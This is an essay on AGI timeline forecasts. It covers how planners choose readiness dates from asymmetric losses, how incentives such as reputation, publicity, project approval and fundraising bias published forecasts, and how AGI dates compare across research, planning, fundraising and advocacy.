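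AGI forecasters face similar choices. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, while skilled general forecasters have the opposite strengths, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group. They also report that question framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. If a different framing added 10 years to the lognormal forecast's median without changing sigma, the 10 percent date would move from mid-2029 to 2032. With the median still at 8 years, the 10 percent date would be 2030 with a sigma of 0.6 and 2028 with a sigma of 1.2.

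Rudner and Douglas are right that an AGI probability isn't free of value judgements, but a planner can still reasonably ask for one that nobody has adjusted on her behalf. Suppose a forecaster who believes the lognormal forecast worries about unprepared governments and shortens the median from 8 years to 6 to be safe. The official, unaware of this, applies her rule to the new numbers and gets late 2028. The forecaster actually believes there is only about a 5 percent chance of AGI by then, so she is now planning as though a late year were 17 times as bad as an idle one, because the date includes both her caution and the forecaster's. Jeffrey's advice is therefore still good practice, even though his philosophical case is incomplete. Forecasters should keep the harm that errors would do to users out of the probabilities as far as they can, and say which judgement calls remain.

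### Planning without a likeliest date

Sarma and colleagues want planners to put less weight on probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like September 11, 2001 without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and require preparation. With this approach, a government can prepare for AGI in 2029 without anyone claiming that 2029 is the most likely year.

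The review also gives different policies different dates, so a government with one forecast can justifiably plan around several. Security measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability does far more harm than building a testing programme too soon. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecast. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear in the data, although governments need years to set up the systems that deliver it.

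*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a simple case for preparing early. Much of the work wastes little if it proves unnecessary and is enormously valuable if it doesn't, and waiting too long is like trying to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the door. In the planner's formula, $b$ is small and $a$ is very large.

Someone who can choose $a$ freely can get almost any date. At $a = 99b$, the lognormal forecast gives a readiness date of the end of 2027. Sarma and colleagues make the same objection, that asymmetric costs can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. They add that the costs of acting too early are easy to undercount. Regulation, for example, may favour large companies over start-ups, or discourage research that nobody will know was missing. If the official has overlooked two-thirds of the cost of an idle year, the true ratio is 3 to 1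 instead of 9 to 1, and her date moves from mid-2029 to spring 2031.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects to planning around any single date. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80 percent interval runs from 3 years to 100. He also breaks down a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI early, into US presidential terms. It gives a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that, and 24 percent later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65 percent of the probability.

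Ord recommends that people spread their efforts, with governments hedging more against early arrival and some people also starting projects that take years to have an effect. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time is about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. Critics reply that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AGI comes early. People who share a forecast can still disagree about this, because the dispute is over how useful each kind of work would be. Ord's advice also suits a whole community better than it suits the official, who has one agency to build and must put a date in the plan.

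### A test for a justified shift

A shift in date is justified if the author can state the underlying distribution and the losses used to choose the date, and if those losses fall on the people who will act on the forecast. Otherwise, an author who profits from being believed could include that profit in the loss function and justify any date. Gneiting argues that forecasters and those who evaluate them should agree in advance on the scoring rule, or on a summary such as the mean or a quantile. Setting the losses in advance helps here too, because an author who starts with a convenient date can always find a ratio of losses to fit it.

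Readers who have the distribution can calculate that ratio as $(1-F(d))/F(d)$, the chance that AGI arrives after date $d$ divided by the chance that it arrives by then. On the lognormal forecast, a plan to be ready by the end of 2028 implies that a late year is about 15 times as bad as an idle one. An official can defend or abandon that figure in front of a budget committee, which isn't possible with a date alone.

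The official who plans for mid-2029 passes the test, as long as she calls it a readiness date and doesn't tell the committee that AGI will probably be here by then. A founder who uses the same forecast to tell investors to expect AGI in mid-2029 fails. He may be able to state the distribution, but his investors lose money if AGI comes late, so a date chosen for them would be later than the median. A forecaster who gives each audience a different distribution also fails, because at least one audience hears something the forecaster doesn't believe.

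## How incentives distort what forecasters report

A forecaster can also shift a date for reasons unrelated to her users' losses. She may want people to notice that she was right, or she may need to get a railway approved or sell shares. Economists and planning researchers have measured how such motives affect published forecasts, but almost never forecasts about AI. In most of the cases they studied, the published figures are clearly biased in one direction, but researchers disagree about why.

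### The reward for being right soon

Many technology forecasts have no scheduled date for checking them. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a high chance of arriving by 2045. If it arrives in 2030, she gets the credit then, but if it doesn't arrive, nobody can mark her down until 2045. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that this difference in timing rewards forecasters for overstating the chance of an early arrival.

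Their argument starts from scoring rules that normally reward honesty. Under a *strictly proper* rule, a forecaster who wants the best average score can do no better than report exactly what she believes. Now suppose the organiser rewards her as soon as the event happens, and she values a reward less the longer she has to wait for it. Her score matters most to her in the futures where the event comes soon, so she should tailor her forecast to those futures. Let $F(t)$ be the probability she honestly gives to arrival by time $t$, $T$ the actual time of arrival and $r$ her yearly discount rate. With a standard rule for scoring a whole distribution of dates, the report that pays her best is

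$$G(t) = F(t)\,\frac{E[e^{-rT}\mid T\le t]}{E[e^{-rT}]}.$$

The fraction is the average value to her today of a reward if the event happens by time $t$, divided by the average across all possible dates. Earlier rewards are worth more to her today, so the fraction is never below 1, and she never reports a probability lower than the one she believes.

If she thinks the event is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years, her honest median is 10 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, reporting a median of about 7.6 years pays best, and at 10 percent, about 5.7 years. For the lognormal AGI forecast with a median of 8 years, a 5 percent rate lowers the best-paying median to about 6 years, moving it from the end of 2034 to the end of 2032.

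The incentive reverses for events that can fail early but not succeed early. A football team can be knocked out of the World Cup weeks before the final, but it can't win until the final. A forecaster who wants early credit therefore has an incentive to understate the team's chances.

Hoga and Lehmann tested the theory on Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards reputation points soon after a question's answer is known. They sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand. Of these, 775 were fixed-date questions, such as which party would control the US Senate after an election. Another 798 were open-date questions, about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. The main test used the predictions of 202 active forecasters on these two groups.

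The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated on fixed-date questions. Events they gave a 25 percent chance happened 23.2 percent of the time when the question had a fixed date, but only 17.1 percent of the time when the date was open. The gap was larger for more likely events. According to the fitted model, forecasters gave an average of 79 percent to open-date events that happened 70 percent of the time.

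Elections account for about a quarter of the fixed-date predictions but only 3 percent of the open-date ones, so Hoga and Lehmann reweighted the predictions to balance the topics. They also compared each person's open-date and fixed-date predictions, in case the two kinds of question attract different people. Neither step changed the gap much. The gap also remained when they kept only each person's first forecast on a question, or only the last.

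This doesn't prove that impatience causes the gap, because nobody can observe what the forecasters privately believed. Hoga and Lehmann concede that a mental bias specific to open-date questions would produce the same gap. Their best evidence against such a bias comes from 197 questions of the World Cup type, where forecasts tended to be too low, consistent with the theory. But the pattern was less clear, and most of those questions were about competitions.

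Slow updating could produce both patterns. The chance that a war will start by December should fall with every peaceful month, and a team's chance of winning the cup should rise with every round it survives. If forecasters adjust too slowly, their forecasts would be too high on the first question and too low on the second. But the gap was nearly as large in first forecasts, which can't be out of date, as in the full data.

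The gap also looks too large for ordinary impatience. If discounting alone explains the difference between 23.2 and 17.1 percent, forecasters must have given about 46 percent more weight to points for an early "yes" than to points at the deadline. Even if an early "yes" brought the points forward by the full 227 days of the average forecast horizon, that weighting would require a discount rate of roughly 60 percent a year. Other causes probably contribute, though some people may be that impatient about reputation points. Hoga and Lehmann, by contrast, suspect that their test understates the incentive, because people dislike lying and may not have thought through how the scoring works.

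Only 2 to 3 percent of the predictions concerned AI, and most looked less than a year ahead. In theory, the distortion grows with the horizon, so it should be worse for AGI. But it depends on the forecaster being rewarded if the predicted event happens. Someone who answers an anonymous survey of AI researchers gets no such reward, while a public commentator may get a large one. A commentator who names a single early year, such as 2027, also risks being visibly wrong by January 2028. The incentive to distort is stronger for someone who gives a wide range of dates and puts a lot of probability on the next few years, because they get credit if AGI comes soon and can point to the rest of the range if it doesn't.

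### Standing out and fitting in

Forecasters who want publicity have a reason to publish different forecasts even if they all believe the same thing. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled economists who have the same information and therefore agree on the odds. Some of their customers monitor accuracy closely. Others need a forecast only occasionally and go to whoever did best last time, so forecasters benefit from being among the few who were right.

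Suppose 100 economists agree on the odds for next year's growth: a 40 percent chance of 2 percent growth, 20 percent each for 1 and 3 percent, and 10 percent each for 0 and 4 percent. Those who name the right figure share the new customers equally. If all of them say 2 percent, each has a 40 percent chance of getting a hundredth of the customers. An economist who switches to 4 percent has a 10 percent chance of getting them all, which is 25 times better on average. Others will switch too, until 40 economists say 2 percent, 20 each say 1 and 3, and 10 each say 0 and 4. At that point nobody gains by switching. The published forecasts have the same spread as the odds all 100 agree on, and a journalist would report that economists are divided.

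In a 1997 staff report, Laster and colleagues tested the idea on twenty years of growth forecasts from the survey *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. They sorted the forecasters into six groups by employer. Those at banks and industrial companies, which have good reason to want accuracy, stayed closest to the average forecast, while independent forecasters, who gain the most from publicity, strayed furthest. The average was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy could have done better by copying it.

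People choose their employers, however, and economists with unusual views may be more likely to start their own firm. Forecasters who are overconfident in their own analysis would also stray from the average. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* offers a simpler explanation than strategic behaviour for bias in economic surveys. Forecasters may have a lopsided loss function, in which errors in one direction are worse for them than equal errors in the other. The paper shows that standard tests can hardly distinguish such forecasters from irrational ones. A lopsided loss function explains forecasts that lean in one direction better than it explains forecasts scattered on both sides of the average.

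Wanting publicity and wanting a good reputation can distort forecasts in opposite directions. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares the two incentives. In a winner-take-all contest, forecasters exaggerate their differences. If they mainly want to seem well informed, they have a reason to move their forecasts towards what everyone already expects.

For example, suppose most people expect AGI in 2040 and an analyst's own research points to 2030. She trusts both equally, so her honest forecast is 2035. An audience that expects honesty will infer that her research pointed to 2030, and will later judge her skill by how close 2030 was to the truth. But her best guess is 2035, so she would prefer the audience to think her research pointed there, and she publishes 2037 or 2038. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that audiences eventually come to expect this. In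 their model, forecasts then stop leaning towards the consensus but become less precise.

Nobody has repeated the comparison by employer for AI forecasts. A newsletter writer is probably closer to being in a contest, and a university researcher closer to protecting a reputation. Neither motive specifically favours early dates. A contest rewards 2028 and 2080 alike if few others have named them, so the desire for publicity doesn't settle the dispute between Taylor and Alexander over whether AGI dates lean early. That desire does make a single striking date weak evidence of what its author believes. In Laster and colleagues' model, the full set of published dates remains informative because their distribution matches the probabilities that all the forecasters privately accept.

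### Winning approval for a project

Public works provide one of the best records of forecasts written to win approval. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries, worth $90 billion. They compared each project's final construction cost, adjusted for inflation, with the forecast made when the decision to build was taken. The forecast was too low for 86 percent of projects. Overruns averaged 28 percent across all projects, 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

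Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying best explained the low cost estimates. They ruled out honest technical mistakes, which should fall about equally above and below the true cost and shrink as methods improve. Optimism could explain the low estimates, but they doubted that a whole profession would stay naive for 70 years. The remaining explanations were financial and political, since a low estimate helps to get a project built and the penalty for being wrong is usually small. They didn't claim final proof, because they couldn't determine anyone's intentions from cost figures.

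*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that the first step of this argument is mistaken. Suppose three equally useful bridges would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate $80 million, $100 million and $120 million, which is right on average. The government builds the bridge with the lowest estimate, and it goes 25 percent over budget. Nobody lied or was too optimistic. The overrun happened because the government chose the bridge whose cost had been underestimated. This also weakens the point about learning, since engineers whose estimates are right on average have no obvious fault to correct.

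To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the selected projects overran by about 15 percent on average. With a standard deviation of 50 percent, the average overrun was about 30 percent, close to the average that Flyvbjerg and colleagues had found in real projects. Overruns were also larger when competition between projects was tougher.

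The simulation can't show how much of the real overrun comes from selection, because that would require knowing how wrong the estimates were for projects that nobody built. Eliasson and Fosgerau say that they refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

Some of that evidence comes from planners. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) quotes a planner at a British local authority: "You will often as a planner know the real costs." The planner said it was hard to pass these on to politicians, who knew that high costs reduced the chance of national funding. In the United States, a young planner told the researcher Martin Wachs that she had estimated 2,000 to 3,000 daily passengers for a tram extension. An elected official told her to raise the estimate to 12,000 to 15,000, the number he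 thought he needed for a federal grant. When she refused, he asked her superior to give the job to someone else.

These are clear accounts of strategic misrepresentation, and a selection effect can't explain them. But they come from a few people, and Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. The interviews show that some planners and officials knowingly published false figures, but not how much of the 28 percent resulted from this.

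Comparing rail with roads comes closer to a test of whether a forecast's purpose affects its accuracy. Passenger numbers on 25 rail projects averaged 51 percent below forecast. On 183 road projects, traffic averaged 9.5 percent above forecast, with about as many forecasts too high as too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had speculated that funding methods might explain why cost overruns were smaller on roads. Much American road money is distributed by formula, so an attractive estimate does little to win funding, whereas large rail and bridge projects more often have to win a vote. Rail projects also tend to be more complex, and if they face stiffer competition, selecting projects by their forecasts would by itself make rail forecasts look worse.

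The argument became bitter in 2018, when two construction researchers, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, called several of these findings myths. They objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build and preferred the later budget in the construction contract, which usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018). They agreed that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging a builder, but argued that judging whether legislators were well informed requires the figure available when the legislators decided.

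The critics also called the sample unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had said so in 2002, but believed the missing projects had probably gone worse, since managers of failed projects have little reason to share their data. They also cited later samples of up to 2,062 projects that supported the original results. Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian projects had found overruns in 95 percent of them.

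A different Australian dataset shows how much the handling of data matters. The Grattan Institute, a think tank, found cost overruns in only 34 percent of 542 projects. But according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, it had removed 56 projects with very large overruns and assumed no early overrun where early cost figures were missing.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blamed overruns on complexity and changes to what was being built. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that planners underestimate these things in project after project, so the underlying cause is human bias. In 2002 they had rejected optimism as a primary cause, but by 2018 they listed overconfidence alongside deception and called the two complementary. They also repeated that honest errors would be close to random, five years after Eliasson and Fosgerau had shown that honest errors need not be. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion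 that estimates written to win approval were too low much more strongly than the claim that most of the people who wrote them were lying.

The percentages don't transfer to AI, because they describe the cost of building fairly familiar things. Also, a low cost estimate helps any project, whereas an early AGI forecast helps some policy campaigns and hurts others. The selection effect transfers much better, because it requires only uncertain forecasts and someone who chooses among them. If a ministry funds the research proposals that promise the earliest results, it should expect delays even if every applicant is honest. The problem should be worse than with bridges, because forecasts of AI research are less certain than estimates of construction costs.

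### Raising money from investors

Infrastructure also provides an early example of a fundraising forecast. Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel tunnel between Britain and France, sold shares to the public in 1987. Its prospectus described the tunnelling techniques as well proven and called 10 percent a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80 percent over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues wrote in 2002 that investors could easily have taken the published figure for the average of the possible outcomes when it was the best one. The legal duties attached to a prospectus did not prevent Eurotunnel from presenting the figure this way. An AI forecaster does something similar by giving the date by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving to an audience that expects the median.

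A larger sample comes from special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs). A SPAC is a listed company with no business of its own that raises money and then merges with a private company, which becomes listed without a conventional public offering. American companies seldom publish revenue projections in a conventional offering, partly because a legal protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover those offerings. Lawyers widely assumed the protection did cover SPAC mergers, so companies that listed this way often published projections for several years ahead.

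In *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (2022), Elizabeth Blankespoor, Bradley Hendricks and Gregory Miller compared these projections with later revenues and found that only about a third of the companies they could check had met or beaten them. In 2024 the US securities regulator adopted rules that ended SPACs' legal protection for such projections.

The misses alone don't show why the projections were too high. Many of the companies were young and had little revenue to extrapolate from, and their founders may have been sincerely optimistic. If SPAC managers preferred to merge with the companies that had the most impressive projections, they would also have been disappointed for the same reason as the government with its three bridges. A fair test would compare these companies with similar ones that published projections in conventional offerings, but there are very few of those.

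SPAC projections resemble AI fundraising forecasts more closely than railway budgets do, since many came from young technology companies seeking capital. The comparison works best for revenue, which investors can check against audited accounts within a year or two. It also works better for a start-up's private pitch than for a document like Anthropic's prospectus, where the company had strong legal reasons to be cautious.

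### Planning for one's own use

People who forecast for their own use have no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but they can still be badly wrong in a predictable direction. Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who joined a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The expert had known how similar teams fared when he made his first estimate, but hadn't thought to use that knowledge.

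That is only one anecdote, but companies have also run internal forecasting on a larger scale. Google let its employees trade contracts that paid out if a stated event happened, such as a product launching on time, and a contract's price served as a forecast of the event's probability. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied these markets, along with others at Ford and an unnamed materials company, in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The markets did well overall, with an average squared error as much as 25 percent lower than that of the companies' own experts. The most notable flaw at any of the three companies was that Google's markets were too optimistic.

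The flaws generally shrank over time. More experienced and more successful traders bet against them, while less skilled traders left. AI laboratories could expect a similar improvement on questions that resolve every few months, such as whether a model will be ready by June. They could not expect it on questions about AGI, because employees would have to trade for years without learning whether they had been too optimistic, and traders who were wrong would not take losses and leave in the meantime.

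The US Social Security Administration forecasts the finances of the national pension system, and Congress relies on these forecasts when it considers changes to the system. In *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015), Konstantin Kashin, Gary King and Samir Soneji compared decades of the forecasts with what happened. The forecasts showed little bias until about 2000. After that, most errors made the pension funds look healthier than they turned out to be, and the agency's stated ranges of uncertainty became less reliable.

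In a companion paper based on interviews, the same researchers argue that the errors came more from resisting political pressure than from yielding to it. Pressure over the pension system had grown, and the agency's actuaries had tried hard to shut it out. They also relied heavily on informal judgement. According to the researchers, protecting the forecasts from politicians also made the actuaries slow to respond to new evidence, such as retirees living longer than expected. This explanation rests on interviews, so it is less certain than the record of errors itself.

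The case suggests that making forecasters independent isn't enough to make AI forecasts trustworthy. Independent forecasters have less reason to please a client or a minister, but they can still fail to notice that the world has changed. A team used to defending an early date against sceptics may dismiss signs of a slowdown in AI, and a team used to resisting hype may dismiss signs that progress has sped up.

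## Comparing the dates given for different uses

Since 2023, forecasts of when AI will be able to do people's work have ranged from 2027 to 2116. Both dates, along with 2047, come from one survey of AI researchers, who answered every question for the same purpose, so a gap this wide can occur without a difference in purpose. Purpose therefore may not explain why campaigners and company leaders tend to give earlier dates than researchers.

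### Making two dates comparable

Dates from two forecasts are comparable only if the forecasts concern the same event, use the same statistic and were made at about the same time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports predictions collected from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A campaigner could quote this forecast as "as early as 2027" and a sceptic as "not until 2047". The 50 percent date for a different event, machines becoming able to take over every occupation, was 2116.

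When a forecast was made matters because opinions change quickly. In the previous round, in summer 2022, the median forecast for AI being able to do every task was 2060. Someone who compared that figure with a company statement from late 2023 might have attributed 13 years of the difference to the company's motives, when researchers' own forecasts had shifted by that much.

Comparing dates also requires checking what each forecast assumes. A median that assumes AGI will arrive this century, or that nobody will slow AI down, is earlier than the same forecaster's overall median.

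### Dates from research

Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines can do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, yet the medians were 69 years apart, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. The researchers don't know why. People who got the question about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have changed their answers. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

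The format of the question changed the answers even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, named the years by which they would give the event a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The other half gave its probability within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first format gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the second by 2057. Because the halves were chosen at random, this 17-year gap doesn't reflect a difference in motives. Grace and colleagues can't tell which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

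The journal version came out in October 2025, two years after the survey, although Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had released a preprint within three months of it. A reader who mistakes the 2047 date for a 2025 forecast will compare it with company statements written after two more years of progress. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran another round in 2024. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, described that round's results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and the AI Impacts blog had posted nothing newer by May 2026.

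The best source of more recent dates is a panel that regularly answers questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions. The institute's own milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour to run. The median forecast for reaching it was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

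Both medians assume that the event happens before 2100. The institute first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI existed, and the median answer in both groups was 80 percent. It then asked for a year, assuming that this would happen. For the experts, 2050 therefore corresponds to an overall chance of about 40 percent (half of 80). They gave 2065 as the year with a 75 percent chance on the same assumption, or 60 percent overall, so their unconditional median is around 2057. The assumption therefore makes the headline date about seven years earlier, though this figure is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

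### Dates from planning

For several years, the best-known date from a planning exercise came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It had to decide how much to spend on risks from AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the organization set up a team to investigate the beliefs behind its choice of causes, which asked, among other things, whether AI would come soon.

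In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would match that of the Industrial Revolution. She based this on how much computing power the training would take, which she estimated partly by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Her median was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040, although her purpose hadn't changed, so two forecasts can easily differ by ten years even when they serve the same purpose.

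Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the results of using other people's estimates in Cotra's model. The estimates came from a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, which rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Some of the superforecasters' answers could serve as inputs to the model, and using them moved its median to about 2080. This is forty years later than the date in Cotra's revision, even though the event, the model and the year of the forecast all matched closely.

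AI companies also plan, but most of the dates they publish are targets, such as OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a timeline of the company's own work that ends with AI designing its successors, a step dated "20XX?". The text adds that this could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". A company that orders chips years ahead must rely on some date, but this timeline doesn't reveal one.

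### Dates from fundraising

Pitches to investors often give dates for something other than AGI. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This forecast about competition gives investors a deadline for putting money in, which is more useful to a company seeking money now than a median date for AGI would be. The 2028 date for superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's letter is closer to the kind of date researchers give, but the line the press quoted doesn't include a probability.

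People who raise money for AI start-ups don't always forecast early dates for AGI. Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, and has publicly argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts him with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose median was then about 2031. If purpose alone determined the date, Erdil should have given the earlier one. He may still benefit from his view, since a start-up that expects AGI to be far off can tell investors there will be time to earn money before it arrives.

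AI safety charities need donors to believe that the danger is near enough to matter but far enough away for their money to help. If a charity needs three years to train researchers, predicting disaster in eighteen months gives donors a reason to give elsewhere. Near the end of 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked donors for $6 million by December 31. The sum and the deadline were fundraising targets, not evidence about when AGI will arrive. The institute's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had argued in a book that autumn that the outcome of building superintelligence is easier to predict than its timing. The institute, one of the most alarmed charities in the field, thus based its public case on how bad the outcome would be and gave no date for it.

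### Dates from advocacy

People who testify to legislators often use the "as early as" form. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that AGI might come in as little as three years. Others give a date for a specific danger, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did in July 2023 when he warned senators that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. In its 2025 advice to the US government, Anthropic gave a date for "powerful AI" itself, late 2026 or early 2027.

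The most urgent recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, which publishes both research and policy proposals. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast was late partly because they had been finishing a policy scenario and a post on domestic regulation. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI. By November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027. They changed their minds after METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

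Their forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but regulation might cause one. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and no chance if somebody does. If the forecaster also gives a 30 percent chance of a slowdown, the overall chance is 42 percent, so the unconditional median falls after 2027. An advocate has a good reason to publish the conditional date, because legislators need to know what will happen if they do nothing. The date becomes misleading when someone else quotes it without the condition.

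Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also oppose drastic policies based on expecting imminent superintelligence, so their late date supports their recommendations as much as an early date supports Lifland's. But their date is for the spread of AI through the economy, which could take decades even if superhuman AI researchers were built next year.

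### The four uses side by side

| Use | Forecaster and date of forecast | Event | Statistic | Date given | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines better at every task | Median | 2047 | 24 |
| Research | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | Median | 2116 | 93 |
| Research | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | Median, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |
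| Research | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | Same | 2047 | 21 |
| Planning | Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Median | 2050 | 30 |
| Planning | Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | Median | 2040 | 18 |
| Planning | OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | None (target) | March 2028 | 2.4 |
| Fundraising | Anthropic's pitch, reported April 2023 | Leaders too far ahead to catch | None stated | 2025–26 | 2 to 3 |
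| Fundraising | Aschenbrenner, November 2026 | Superintelligence | None stated | 2028 | 1 to 2 |
| Advocacy | Saunders, September 2024 | AGI | "As little as" | 2027 | 3 |
| Advocacy | Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | None stated | Late 2026 or early 2027 | About 2 |
| Advocacy | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely", if no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | About 1 |
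| Advocacy | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Transformed economy | None stated | Decades away | Decades |

Excluding the sceptics, the research rows have horizons of 20 years or more, while the fundraising and advocacy rows have horizons of three years or less. This difference may not be due to intended use, because no two rows from different uses match in event, statistic and the date the forecast was made. The research rows give medians, and the fundraising and advocacy rows don't. The rows are also examples, not a random sample, and people remember a pitch or a testimony partly because its date is startling.

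The 23-year gap between the dates from Lifland and colleagues and the institute's experts may have causes other than the forecasts' purposes. A company could replace its AI researchers well before AI outperforms good lawyers, accountants and managers at an acceptable price, so the institute's event should come later. The institute's panel also answered about six months earlier, before the evidence that changed Lifland's mind. Lifland's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which makes his date earlier. The panel's condition narrows the gap, because without it the experts' median would be about seven years later. Nobody has measured how much the different events, the six months or the slowdown assumption contribute, so purpose could explain much of the gap or none of it.

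### Public statements and surveys

AI Impacts (2015) compared the dates for human-level AI that people volunteered in public with the dates that researchers gave in surveys. The median public statement was earlier by less than a decade, "at a very rough estimate". AI Impacts attributed the difference mainly to what makes people speak up, since survey respondents can't gain much attention from their answers and don't have to feel strongly enough to write a book.

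People who expect AI within ten years worry about it more than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more, and publishers prefer alarming books. Late dates can also go unmentioned because of a book's topic. If ten authors write about the year 2050 and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the rest may leave it out, in which case the published record will contain only early dates.

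Careless record-keeping makes this worse. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. One collection of AI predictions counted this as a prediction by Kurzweil, who said yes, but not by Kapor, who said no. The same collection had several predictions of "70 years" from a group who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". It recorded only those who chose the first.

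AI Impacts also noted that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field. This selection effect influences both surveys of AI researchers and public statements, so subtracting one from the other can't show how large it is. The estimate of less than a decade dates from a time when median forecasts were typically several decades away. It can't apply unchanged to today's shortest forecasts, because a forecast for next year can't be eight years too early in the same way.

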